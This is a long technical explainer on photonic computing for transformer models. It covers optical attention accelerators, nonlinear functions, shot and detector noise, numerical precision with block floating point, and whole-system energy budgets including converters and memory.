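Steps 1 and 3 are matrix multiplications, but the model calculates both matrices from the text it is processing, so nobody can set the optics in advance.

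Attention's share of the work grows with the length of the text. In a standard layer whose activations are w numbers wide, multiplying by the fixed weights takes about 12w² MACs per token, and attention to n tokens adds about 2nw. At a width of 4,096, attention adds 4% for a text of 1,000 tokens and doubles the total at about 25,000 tokens. An optical core that could only use fixed weights would therefore still be useful for short prompts, but much less useful for long documents.

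Interferometer meshes are the worst fit for attention, because a computer has to calculate new settings for every new matrix. The keys for 1,000 tokens, at 64 numbers each, would fill 504 matrices of 12 by 12. Calculating their settings would take an ordinary processor about 0.76 seconds, at the 1.5 milliseconds per matrix that Zhu and colleagues give, and a model repeats attention many times in every layer. Dedicated circuits could do the calculation faster, but slow phase shifters would still take 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds to program, roughly 100 to 100,000 times as long as the optical multiplication takes.

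### Making both matrices fast

The usual solution is to write both matrices onto light with fast modulators. *Lightening-Transformer* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an accelerator that does this. It multiplies the same way as the design by Hamerly and colleagues, but spreads each vector over 12 wavelengths instead of sending it as a series of pulses.

Each core has a 12 by 12 grid of these multipliers. Each modulated vector is shared across a whole row or column, so 288 modulated signals feed 1,728 MACs each cycle. Without sharing, the core would need 3,456 signals. The modulators can switch to new numbers in about 10 trillionths of a second, and the design runs at 5 billion cycles per second. Electronics handle softmax, the other nonlinear functions and storage.

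The savings depend on having many queries ready at once, as in prefill. During decode, each attention calculation compares one new query with all the earlier keys, so it would use only one of the grid's 12 rows unless the model shares keys among several attention calculations. Batching requests from different users doesn't help, because each user's text has its own keys.

Lightening-Transformer's results come from simulation. The paper tested its multiplier in optical circuit software, where a random 12-number product was about 3% off, and estimated speed and energy with its own simulator. It found at least 2.6 times less energy use and 12 times less delay than earlier photonic designs. The workloads were BERT and an image classifier, which process a whole input at once, so the results don't cover decode. The default precision was only 4 bits.

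The estimates for the main successors come from the same simulator. *DxPTA* (Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for versions that fit in small devices, and found some that need less than 5 watts, compared with about 15 for the original. Serunjogi and colleagues estimate that MDTransformer, the design that uses four modes of light, would save 40.4% of the area and 63.6% of the power. If the simulator's figures are too optimistic for a part that all these designs share, such as the converters, the estimates for every design will be too.

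A chip called DUET has run attention in hardware, though very slowly. Its design, described by Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, relies on a heater's effect on light growing with the square of its voltage. One arm of the circuit receives the sum of two numbers and the other receives their difference, so subtracting one arm's reading from the other's leaves a multiple of their product, as in the design by Hamerly and colleagues. Each cell handles four pairs of numbers, and the light passing through it adds up their effects.

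DUET carried out both attention multiplications for a language model with 25.8 million weights, and digital processors did everything else. The model's text stayed on topic but contained grammatical mistakes and false statements. Ning and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's small size and limited training data. The chip had about 5 effective bits and took in new numbers 12,500 times per second. At that rate, a single cell would need about 21 minutes to multiply 1,000 queries by 1,000 keys of 64 numbers each.

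Ning and colleagues expect a version with fast modulators to reach 9.52 TOPS/W with fixed weights but 4.60 TOPS/W when both matrices change. The drop comes mainly from the digital-to-analog converters, which have to supply two streams of new numbers instead of one. Fast silicon modulators also don't follow the square law exactly, so the circuit would have to combine four readings instead of two.

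### Nonlinear functions

Light passing through ordinary glass or silicon behaves linearly, so doubling the incoming field doubles the outgoing field. A nonlinear function such as GELU scales large and small values differently. Light can't easily do this by itself, because one beam barely affects another.

Most machines apply the function in a digital circuit, which means converting the light to bits and back between layers. *Nonlinear Processing with Linear Optics and Optical Generative AI*, a talk abstract from Imperial College London, calls these conversions the major limit on scaling up optical computing. *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (Park and Park, 2026) argues that, for softmax, they cancel much of the advantage of multiplying with light.

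Electro-optic circuits can apply a nonlinear function without converting the signal to digital form. A photodetector's current directly drives a modulator, whose response follows a curve instead of a straight line. An MIT chip used these circuits between its layers. Each layer still needs detectors, modulators and fresh light, and the hardware limits which curves are possible. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) applies the approach to attention.

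Park and Park propose computing the exponential in softmax with a chain of microrings. Each ring lets through a fraction of the light, and the chain's output is the product of those fractions. With the right settings, that product follows an exponential curve over a limited range. Softmax also divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The design does this with one feedback loop for the whole chip instead of a separate circuit for each channel.

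Ren and colleagues' chip can also apply a simple nonlinear function, PReLU, which leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones. It sends positive values on one wavelength at full strength and negative values on another at reduced strength. But electronics must choose the wavelength based on each value's sign, so light does only the scaling.

Another approach gets nonlinear results from linear optics by changing how numbers enter the light. A beam that crosses a panel set to 0.5 keeps half its field, and a beam that crosses the same panel twice keeps 0.25, the square of the number on the panel. The Imperial talk covers a method of this kind, in which light scatters repeatedly off the same data. *General-Purpose Nonlinear Function Approximation via Linear Integrated Photonics* (2026) instead encodes the data as delays, because the brightness of overlapping beams varies nonlinearly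 with delay. A trained linear readout then approximates softmax over 10 categories of clothing. Both methods need the data in electronic form at the start, so the output of an earlier optical layer would still have to be converted from light to electronic signals.

Fully optical nonlinear functions need a material whose response depends on the light's brightness, for example one that absorbs a smaller share of a strong beam than of a weak one. These effects are usually weak, so the designer has to use intense light or trap the light in a resonator, and often has to amplify it again before the next layer.

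Even a perfect optical nonlinear function would save little in a small core, because the function has to act on the complete sum. In the smaller version of Lightening-Transformer, each analog reading combines 72 products. A sum over 4,096 inputs therefore takes 57 readings, which digital circuits have to add up before the GELU step. The core would have to be far larger, or hold charge for far longer, to form the whole sum in analog.

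Layer normalization is harder still. It subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their spread, so activations of 8 and 3 become 1 and −1. A detector can measure an average by collecting light from many channels, but the circuit then has to rescale every channel by an amount it has just calculated. Ren and colleagues, Ning and colleagues, and Lightening-Transformer all leave this step to electronics.

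### LightGen and what "all-optical" covers

In December 2025, a team led by Yitong Chen at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented LightGen, which it called an all-optical chip for generating images. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip generated images, removed noise, changed artistic styles and produced three-dimensional scenes. Its images of animals measured 512 by 512 pixels.

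*All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), a summary by the photonic computing company Lightelligence, describes the light's path through the device. A spatial light modulator, the kind of adjustable panel used in other lens systems, writes the input onto a beam. Patterned layers then direct the light into an array of optical fibers. Each fiber passes only one light pattern, so it reduces the light that reaches it to a single brightness and phase. Together, the fibers compress the image into 100 such values, and more patterned layers spread these out into a new image.

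The patterned layers contain more than 2 million points, which the team calls photonic neurons. A computer worked out the patterns during training, and manufacturing then fixed them in glass. The panel can change the input, but a new artistic style needs a different set of output layers.

Glass layers and fibers are linear at ordinary brightness. If that holds throughout LightGen, everything between the panel and the camera amounts to multiplication by one fixed matrix, and the only nonlinear steps are writing the input and measuring the output's brightness. Good images from such a simple calculation would be impressive, but LightGen doesn't perform attention, and its makers haven't shown it generating text.

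Lightelligence reports a speed of 35,700 TOPS and an efficiency of 664 TOPS/W for LightGen, both more than 100 times the figures for Nvidia's A100. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025), the team measured end-to-end time and energy, using fairly old input devices. The speed and efficiency figures imply that LightGen draws about 54 watts. The patterned glass uses no power, so the equipment around it must use all of this.

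The comparison with a GPU is still hard to interpret. LightGen's layers do one job, whereas a GPU can load a different model. The TOPS figure also depends on how the team counts operations in glass. If the optics do amount to one matrix that passes through 100 values, a computer could reproduce the same result with far fewer multiplications than there are paths between the layers. Lightelligence also gives a theoretical speed of 5.69 billion TOPS, about 160,000 times the experimental figure, which assumes a much faster input panel.

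Other optical image generators rely on electronics. *Optical generative models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small digital network that turns random noise into patterns, which an optical system then turns into images. LightGen's own developers accept that electronics are hard to avoid in more complex tasks. *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that strong nonlinear operations, programmability and low noise remain difficult to achieve with optics alone, while adding electronics takes more time and power.

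### Light has no dense memory

A language model has to keep the keys and values of a conversation for seconds or minutes. Light is hard to store because it doesn't stay still. A chip can delay light in a long waveguide, but a 100-nanosecond delay takes about 12 meters. Even with the very low losses that Ren and colleagues report, 0.027 decibels per centimeter, only about one part in 1,700 of the light would reach the end.

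Optical components can store fixed weights, but they take up far too much space for a large model. Among the smallest are patches of phase-change material 3 micrometers across. Storing eight billion weights, one per patch, would take about 720 square centimeters, slightly more than the area of a 300-millimeter silicon wafer, even with no gaps or waveguides between the patches. Electronic memory can hold the same number of 16-bit weights in a stack of chips about a centimeter across.

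Zhu and colleagues' 2026 review lists other components that keep their settings without power, including ferroelectric devices and tiny mechanical switches. Wear is already a problem for phase-change patches and could limit some of these too, because keys and values need constant rewriting. The model produces new ones in every layer for each token it reads or generates.

"All-optical" therefore usually describes only the path between an input modulator and a detector. LightGen needs no separate memory for its weights because they are part of the glass. A chip for large language models would have to load different weights for each layer and keep a growing record of the text. With current technology, both have to stay in electronic memory and pass through converters each time the optical core uses them.

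## How precise can an analog optical calculation be?

An analog optical processor never gives exactly the right answer, and the same calculation comes out slightly different each time. Engineers often express the error as a number of effective bits:

effective bits = −log₂(error ÷ full range of the output)

Each extra bit of precision halves the error, so 4 bits corresponds to an error of about 6%, 8 bits to 0.4% and 10 bits to 0.1%. Brighter light can reduce the error from random noise, but not the rest, which comes from imperfect components.

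### Shot noise

Light reaches a detector as separate photons, which arrive at random. A beam that delivers 100 photons on average might deliver 92 in one reading and 109 in the next. This variation is called shot noise. If the average is n photons, the typical variation is √n, which gives:

signal-to-noise ratio = n ÷ √n = √n

The error is 10% with 100 photons and 1% with 10,000. Each extra bit of precision halves the error, which takes four times as many photons. A perfect detector needs about 256 photons for 4 bits, 65,536 for 8 bits and a million for 10 bits.

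Shot noise matters more in optics than in ordinary electronics because each photon carries a lot of energy. Hamerly and colleagues calculate that the smallest unit of energy in an optical signal is 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as in an electrical one. An optical signal therefore contains far fewer units than an electrical signal of the same energy, so random variation in their number is larger relative to the signal.

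Subtraction makes the problem worse. Many designs handle negative numbers by subtracting one detector's reading from another's, which cancels most of the signal but none of the noise. Suppose two detectors receive 5,200 and 4,800 photons. Each reading is accurate to about 1.4%, but the difference is 400 with a typical error of 100, or 25%.

*Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) notes that special quantum states of light can have less shot noise. But Hamerly and colleagues expect that preparing every beam this way would use more energy than it saved.

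### Less than one photon per multiplication

Shot noise depends on the total number of photons that reach the detector, and a detector usually adds up many products. If 1,000 products contribute one photon each on average, the detector receives 1,000 photons and the sum is accurate to about 3%. With 100,000 products, an average of a hundredth of a photon each gives the same total and the same accuracy. Most products then contribute no photon to a particular reading, but this doesn't matter because only the sum is needed.

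Hamerly and colleagues simulated this effect in networks that recognize handwritten digits. A network with layers 100 neurons wide needed 5 to 10 photons per MAC to stay close to its normal accuracy, while one with layers 1,000 wide needed only 0.5 to 1. AlexNet, an older image classifier, needed about 20. Its first layer, which adds up only 363 products at a time, was the most sensitive to noise. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in simulated language models, where the optical energy per MAC fell in proportion to the model's width.

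A team at Cornell University confirmed the principle in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*. The team used a phone screen and a light modulator to multiply 505,521 pairs of numbers at once. With 0.001 detected photons per multiplication, or about 500 in total, the error was about 6%, mostly from shot noise. The team then ran a small digit-recognition network on 130 test images. It was about 99% accurate with 3.2 photons per multiplication and more than 90% accurate with 0.64.

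The machine as a whole used far more energy than that. The screen produced much more light than the experiment needed, filters removed most of it, and the electronics used energy too. The Cornell team estimates that a well-designed system could use 10⁻¹⁶ joules per multiplication in total, about 400 times the energy of the 0.64 photons. Hamerly and colleagues' near-term estimate is a few picojoules per output. At 3 picojoules and 1,000 inputs, each MAC would use more than 20,000 times the energy of one photon. Practical machines will therefore use far more energy than the minimum set by shot noise.

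### Noise from the detector and amplifier

A detector's electronics add noise even in the dark. Heat makes charges in the circuit move at random, and the amplifier that boosts the detector's signal adds noise of its own. Hamerly and colleagues put the amplifier noise in a typical receiver at about 1,000 electrons per reading. Unlike shot noise, it stays the same however bright the light is. If each photon releases one electron and the fixed noise is σ electrons, the ratio becomes:

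signal-to-noise ratio = n ÷ √(n + σ²)

With σ at 1,000, this gives the following requirements:

| Effective bits | Photons per reading, shot noise only | Photons per reading, with amplifier noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 66,000 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 291,000 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1.67 million |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 17.7 million |

At low precision, the amplifier's noise dominates. Because that noise is fixed, doubling the light doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, so each extra bit takes about twice the light. Shot noise becomes dominant between 9 and 10 bits, and the factor rises toward four.

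*Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge* (2022) gives a similar figure for a real receiver, whose shot noise would overtake its thermal noise at about 1.6 million photons per reading. The signal-to-noise ratio would then be about 1,000, far more than the task required, so trying to reach the shot-noise limit with such a receiver would waste laser power.

A smaller detector produces less noise because it has less capacitance, so it needs less charge to reach a given voltage. For a capacitance of one femtofarad, Hamerly and colleagues calculate thermal noise of only about 12 electrons. Such a detector could work without an amplifier, but it would have to be very close to the circuits it feeds. Cooling the chip also reduces the noise, but Hamerly and colleagues calculate that the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

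Adding up many pulses before each reading also improves precision. *Deep Learning with Coherent VCSEL Neural Networks* (2022) models a system with an uncooled detector, in which thermal noise dominates at low power. The modeled system could still reach 6 to 7 bits with less than one photon per operation.

### How much laser power a calculation needs

The laser has to send out much more light than the detector needs, because the optics lose some of it on the way. Zhu and colleagues estimate the electrical power of the laser with this formula:

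laser power = 10^((S + IL)/10) × 2^b ÷ η × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1^(ER/10))

The terms are:

- S is the weakest light the detector can reliably register, in decibels relative to one milliwatt.
- IL is the insertion loss, the total loss in decibels between the laser and the detector.
- b is the number of output bits.
- η is the share of its electrical power that the laser turns into light.
- ER is the extinction ratio, which compares a modulator's brightest and dimmest output, in decibels. A modulator that never goes fully dark wastes part of its range.

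For example, suppose the detector can register 1 microwatt (S = −30), the optics lose 10 decibels, and the output needs 8 bits. The laser is 20% efficient, and the extinction ratio is 10 decibels, so the modulator still lets through 10% of the light when it is "off". The calculation goes as follows:

1. To deliver 1 microwatt through 10 decibels of loss, the laser has to emit 10 microwatts.
2. Eight bits require 256 levels, which raises this to 2.56 milliwatts.
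3. At 20% efficiency, the laser draws 12.8 milliwatts.
4. Only 90% of the modulator's range is usable, so the final figure is 14.2 milliwatts.

If the optics lose another 3 decibels, or half the remaining light, the laser has to draw 28.4 milliwatts. Losses add up quickly in a large circuit. In the interferometer mesh described earlier, going from 64 to 128 channels would multiply the laser power needed for the longest path by about 30.

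The formula treats S as fixed, so the light required doubles with each extra bit, whereas under shot noise it would quadruple. If the detector can distinguish steps of 1 microwatt at any brightness, 256 levels take 256 microwatts and 512 levels take 512. Treating S as fixed is a good approximation when amplifier noise dominates. For the receiver in the table above, doubling the light for every bit beyond 4 underestimates the light needed by only 11% at 8 bits, but by a factor of more than four at 12. For a one-femtofarad detector, shot noise starts to dominate at about 3 bits, so the formula underestimates the light needed for almost any useful calculation.

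The formula's definitions also vary. Zhu and colleagues define S as a signal-to-noise margin and count output bits. In an earlier version, *SimPhony* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts input bits and defines S as the detector's sensitivity, which makes more sense because the result has to be a power. Adding up many products can produce an output with far more bits than the inputs, so the choice of which bits to count can change the estimated power many times over.

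### Errors that brighter light can't fix

In the Cornell experiment, the error stopped falling at about 0.2%, or 9 bits of precision, once each multiplication used 2 photons or more. The team suspects the remaining error arose because the lenses didn't line up the screen's pixels perfectly with the modulator's and some light leaked between neighboring pixels.

Such leakage is called crosstalk. Hamerly and colleagues simulated lenses that focus light onto a million detectors and found that each detector received about 1% unwanted light from its eight nearest neighbors, or 2% in the worst case. An uncorrected error of 1% would limit the output to 6 to 7 bits. But the leakage follows a fixed pattern, so a computer can calculate most of it in advance and adjust the inputs to compensate. On a chip, crosstalk also occurs when a filter lets through some light of the wrong wavelength. *Broadband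 photonic tensor core with integrated ultra-low crosstalk wavelength multiplexers* describes a chain of filters that reduces unwanted wavelengths to less than a millionth of their power while losing less than 1 decibel of the wanted light. Each channel reached 8 bits of precision.

Fabrication variation also causes errors. A waveguide slightly wider than its neighbor delays light by a different amount, and a splitter meant to divide light equally may send 51% of it one way. Engineers can measure these errors and compensate for them if they stay constant.

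Temperature changes make precision harder to maintain because interferometers and rings drift as the chip warms. The heaters that set one weight also warm the weights next to it, so the chip has to keep correcting its settings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon microring synapses enable photonic deep learning beyond 9-bit precision*, held microring weights to 9 bits using dithering, in which the controller adds a small, known wobble to a setting and measures how the light responds. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a processor with about a million photonic elements, each of which needs active control from dedicated circuits. These circuits take up space and use power, which figures for the optical core alone leave out.

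Drift is also more harmful than random noise of the same size because it can affect many products in the same direction. If 1,000 equal products each have an independent random error of 1%, most errors cancel, and the sum is off by about 0.03%. If a warmer chip makes every product 1% too large, so is the sum. Zhu and colleagues warn that simple models of independent random noise can't capture errors like this, and that design simulators usually only approximate thermal crosstalk, fabrication variation and drift. Accuracy figures from simulation may therefore be too high.

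### What neural networks need

Electronic AI chips have been moving toward lower precision, which should help analog processors. Nvidia's recent chips can multiply 4-bit numbers. That precision is often enough for inference, but training usually needs more. DeepSeek trained its V3 language model with 8-bit numbers in most matrix multiplications but kept a more precise copy of the weights. Training often changes a weight by a tiny amount, such as 0.0001. An 8-bit scale from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008, so rounding would erase the change.

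However, a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers doesn't produce 4-bit answers. It adds up the products with many more bits and rounds the total later. Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*, estimate how many bits the exact sum needs:

output bits ≈ weight bits + input bits + log₂(number of products) − 1

The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers takes 22 bits. Even with 4-bit numbers, it takes 14 bits. McMahon's practical limit for analog computers is about 10 bits, so an optical core loses some of the result in both cases. When a large matrix passes through the core in pieces, the core also rounds each partial sum.

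Networks can tolerate much of this error. Anderson and colleagues ran samples of a small language model's calculations on optical hardware, measured the errors and then simulated the whole model with similar errors. The simulated model predicted text almost as well as normal unless the errors were very large. The attention step tolerated more error than the other layers. But the team had trained the model for 8-bit arithmetic and replaced its usual nonlinear function with one whose output never exceeds 6, which limited large values.

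Ordinary language models often have a few activations much larger than the rest. Electronic chips handle these with floating-point numbers, which give each number its own exponent, as in scientific notation, so 80 and 0.003 can both be accurate to a few digits. An analog core has evenly spaced levels. If an 8-bit scale has to cover −80 to 80, its steps are about 0.63 apart, and a value of 0.3 rounds to zero.

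### Sharing a scale among a group of numbers

Adaptive block floating point reduces this problem by giving each short group of numbers its own scale. Basumallik and colleagues, who all worked at Lightmatter, set the scale to the largest absolute value in the group. Suppose a group of inputs is 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the matching weights are 0.02, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.01:

1. Electronics divide the inputs by 0.4, which gives 1, −0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
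2. They divide the weights by 0.04, which gives 0.5, −0.25, 1 and 0.25.
3. The analog core multiplies the pairs and adds them up, which gives 1.25.
4. Electronics multiply the result by both scales: 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.02, the correct answer.

An activation of 80 elsewhere in the vector no longer affects these four numbers, although small values in its own group would still lose precision. The weights need this conversion only once, but each new input has to be converted. Some digital formats use the same idea. Nvidia's NVFP4, for example, gives each group of 16 four-bit numbers a shared scale.

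Long sums remain a problem even with the scales. With 128 products, the output can be anywhere from −128 to 128, and an 8-bit converter must spread its levels over that whole range. In practice, positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the sum is usually much smaller. Basumallik and colleagues therefore amplify the signal before it reaches the converter. Each doubling captures one more of the least significant bits but gives up one of the most significant, and the converter clips any output that is too large.

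They tested this in simulation with 8-bit weights, inputs and outputs. ResNet50 classifies images, and BERT-Large answers questions about a text, with a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words:

| Products per sum | Amplification | ResNet50 accuracy | BERT-Large score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit digital version | – | 76.13% | 93.15 |
| 8 | None | 75.74% | 93.15 |
| 8 | 16 times | 0.10% | 6.99 |
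| 128 | None | 0.66% | 5.37 |
| 128 | 8 times | 75.23% | 92.88 |
| 128 | 16 times | 74.26% | 93.12 |

Both networks nearly match their digital versions with the right amplification but fail almost completely with the wrong one. Brief extra training brought ResNet50 back to 76.14% accuracy. The best setting differs between networks, so the hardware should be able to adjust it. Amplification also uses energy, though the team estimates that it uses less than a more precise converter would.

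The simulation adds noise after amplification, which favors the method because a stronger signal makes the noise relatively smaller. Shot noise arises earlier, in the detector, so an electronic amplifier would boost it along with the signal. Only more light would reduce it relative to the signal. The method can therefore recover detail that the converter would have rounded away, but not detail already lost in noise. Lightmatter's processor uses the same number format and amplification, and the company reports close to 32-bit accuracy on networks including BERT. These networks are far smaller than current large language models.

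## How much energy does the whole machine use once converters and memory are counted?

Light can multiply two numbers using a small fraction of a picojoule, but the rest of the machine also needs energy to read those numbers from memory, convert them, power the laser and hold the weights in place. A large core spreads the energy used for conversion over many multiplications, but it doesn't reduce the energy needed to fetch a weight from memory.

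### What a converter costs

Engineers estimate the power of a DAC or an ADC with a simple rule:

power = energy per step × 2^bits × conversions per second

Power therefore rises in proportion to speed and doubles with each extra bit. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the energy per step at about 15 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for both kinds of converter at 1 billion conversions per second. An 8-bit converter has 256 steps, so each conversion takes 3.8 picojoules:

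| Bits | Energy per conversion |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 picojoules |
| 6 | 0.96 picojoules |
| 8 | 3.8 picojoules |
| 10 | 15 picojoules |
| 12 | 61 picojoules |

Real converters come close to these figures. *Green Light* (Bhatta and Thakkar, 2026) lists an 8-bit DAC that draws 50 milliwatts at 14 billion conversions per second, or about 3.6 picojoules per conversion. It also lists an 8-bit ADC that draws 2.55 milliwatts at 1 billion conversions per second, or about 2.6 picojoules per conversion.

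The rule is too optimistic for fast ADCs. At 10 billion conversions per second, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues expect a DAC to need 16 femtojoules per step and an ADC 50. An 8-bit ADC that runs ten times as fast would then draw about 33 times as much power, partly because fast ADCs often consist of several slower ones that take turns.

The amplifier between the detector and the ADC can use more energy than either converter. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 30 milliwatts for it at both 1 billion and 10 billion readings per second, which comes to 30 picojoules per reading at the lower speed and 3 picojoules at the higher. Bhatta and Thakkar allow only 3 milliwatts. Differences in assumptions like this can change the estimate for a whole machine severalfold.

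### Energy per multiplication

An N by N core takes in N numbers and puts out N numbers for every N² multiplications, so each conversion serves N MACs. The full budget is:

energy per MAC = (input + output) ÷ N + weight loading ÷ R + steady power ÷ (N² × f)

The terms are:

- Input is the energy needed to fetch one number from memory, convert it and write it onto the light.
- Output is the energy needed to amplify, digitize and store one result.
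- Weight loading is the energy needed to fetch one weight and set it in the core.
- R is the number of input vectors that use a weight before another weight replaces it.
- Steady power covers the laser, the control circuits and any heaters that hold the weights.
- f is the number of vectors per second.

*Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) describes a design for running GPT-3 and breaks down the design's energy use in much the same way. It counts a memory read for every input and every weight, and a memory write for every output.

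A first estimate can leave out memory and steady power. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) assumes 2 picojoules for each DAC conversion and 4 for each ADC conversion, about the same total as for the converters listed by Bhatta and Thakkar. Suppose that setting a weight also takes one DAC conversion. For an 8 by 8 core that uses each weight 100 times, the calculation is:

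1. Input and output conversion take 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 picojoules per MAC.
2. Setting the weights takes 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02 picojoules per MAC.
3. The total is 0.77 picojoules.

The table repeats this for larger cores. Its last two columns add the energy of reading each one-byte weight from HBM, at the 105 picojoules per byte given earlier for Nvidia's A100. The bottom row shows Nvidia's newer B200, for which the same paper gives 0.89 picojoules per 16-bit MAC. All figures are in picojoules per MAC:

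| Processor | Weights used once | Weights used 100 times | Used once, with HBM | Used 100 times, with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 core | 2.75 | 0.77 | 107.6 | 1.82 |
| 64 by 64 core | 2.09 | 0.11 | 107.0 | 1.16 |
| 256 by 256 core | 2.02 | 0.04 | 106.9 | 1.09 |
| B200 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 105.8 | 1.94 |

If the machine uses each weight only once, the optical core uses more energy than the GPU at every size, because setting a weight takes more energy than the GPU needs for the whole multiplication. If it uses each weight 100 times, a 64 by 64 core needs about one eighth of the GPU's energy before memory is included. With memory included, the saving shrinks to 40%, and enlarging the core to 256 by 256 increases the saving very little. The GPU would also use less energy if it worked with 8-bit numbers, as the optical core does.

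The paper's figure for the optical part is 0.02 picojoules per MAC, about 45 times lower than the B200's. However, it includes the energy for conversion only at the inputs and outputs of the whole network, which assumes that the signal stays optical between layers. Most machines convert at every layer, which in a 64 by 64 core adds 0.09 picojoules per MAC, more than four times the optical figure.

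Reading inputs from memory also uses energy. Reading a byte from the A100's L2 cache takes 38 picojoules, about six times as much as the two conversions together, so an optical processor needs small memories right next to its core. Jahannia and colleagues found that the machine's layout made little difference with 64 processing elements, but with 1,024, a bad layout could cause orders of magnitude more memory traffic than a good one for the same work.

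### Power that a larger core doesn't save

In a mesh or a ring bank, each adjustable element carries out about one MAC per cycle. If a heater holds its setting, the energy per MAC is the heater's power divided by the number of cycles per second, whatever the size of the core. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume 25 milliwatts for an interferometer's heater and 2 milliwatts for a ring's:

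| Weight element | At 1 billion vectors per second | At 10 billion vectors per second |
|---|---|---|
| Interferometer with heater | 25 picojoules per MAC | 2.5 picojoules per MAC |
| Microring with heater | 2 picojoules per MAC | 0.2 picojoules per MAC |
| Phase-change element | None | None |

By these figures, the heaters in an interferometer mesh alone use more energy than a B200 at either speed. Materials that hold their setting without power would solve this problem, but some of them absorb more light or wear out.

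The laser's share of the energy depends on how the optics lose light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that total laser power grows as N^1.5 in a ring bank and N^2.5 in a crossbar, while the number of MACs grows as N². Laser energy per MAC therefore falls as a ring bank gets larger but rises as a crossbar does. In a mesh, each extra splitter removes a fraction of the light, so losses eventually cancel any gain from size.

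The same study combines converters, amplifiers, lasers and weights to estimate the best efficiency each design could reach. Memory is not included. Dividing 2 by the TOPS/W figure gives picojoules per MAC:

| Design | Best efficiency | Least energy per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Microring bank | 15 TOPS/W | 0.13 picojoules |
| Interferometer mesh | 10 TOPS/W | 0.2 picojoules |
| Phase-change crossbar | 0.4 TOPS/W | 5 picojoules |

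Ring banks would pass 10 TOPS/W only with matrices of about 100 by 100 and weights that draw no power. IBM's Hermes, an electronic analog chip, already reaches 9.76 TOPS/W. Several of the study's researchers work at IBM, but the comparison still matters because Hermes gets most of the benefit of analog computing without lasers or modulators.

*On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) models a more ambitious design. The design uses fast modulators to write both the weights and the inputs onto light, and sends many wavelengths through each modulator. A router then distributes the wavelengths so that every weight is multiplied by many inputs. In the model, adding wavelengths mostly doesn't keep lowering the energy per MAC, although the simple formula suggests it should. From 2 to 4 bits, every design with about 9 to 64 wavelengths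 can come within 20% of the best efficiency.

The reason is that, as in a ring bank, the wavelengths have to share a limited band, and faster signals take up more of it. For 4 bits, the model requires:

wavelengths × symbols per second ≤ 1.1 trillion

Adding wavelengths therefore means running each one more slowly. The lasers, modulators and detectors each draw the same fixed power but do less work.

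Precision matters far more. Morison and colleagues define bits more strictly than the formula in the previous section, so their figures are 1.79 bits lower for the same error. The table gives both:

| Bits in the model | Effective bits as defined earlier | Best efficiency | Energy per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 TOPS/W | 0.5 picojoules |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.5 TOPS/W | 0.8 picojoules |
| 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 TOPS/W | 1.4 picojoules |
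| 5 | 6.8 | 0.78 TOPS/W | 2.6 picojoules |
| 6 | 7.8 | 0.24 TOPS/W | 8.3 picojoules |

The design uses less energy than the B200's 0.89 picojoules only below about 5 effective bits, again not counting memory. Optical amplifiers are a large part of the problem, because each stage that makes up for the light lost in splitting draws about 1.1 watts and adds noise. The design needs a second stage at 5 bits and above. Morison and colleagues conclude that better amplifiers and lower losses where light enters and leaves a chip would help more than extra wavelengths or faster modulators.

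### What a whole-system simulation found

Zhu and colleagues compared three designs in SimPhony, a simulator that Yin and colleagues developed to model the optics, converters, lasers and memory together. The designs were an interferometer mesh, a microring weight bank and Lightening-Transformer. Each had eight 8-by-8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a 5-gigahertz clock.

The team tested the designs on two jobs, each with about 2.1 million MACs. One was an ordinary layer that turns 512 inputs into 1,024 outputs, for a batch of four vectors. The other was the first multiplication in attention, with four queries and 1,024 keys of 512 numbers each. The mesh couldn't run the attention job because it can't load new matrices fast enough.

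Lightening-Transformer used less energy per operation than the B200. When chip area was also taken into account, it was competitive with the much older A100. The mesh and the ring bank did worse because the energy used by their converters, data movement and control circuits often outweighed the savings from the optics.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. Larger cores and more wavelengths generally improved efficiency, while increases in clock speed brought smaller and smaller gains. Raising precision increased energy use by far the most. Under the converter rule, going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies the energy of each conversion by 16, as does going from 8 to 12. The review calls this a "precision wall".

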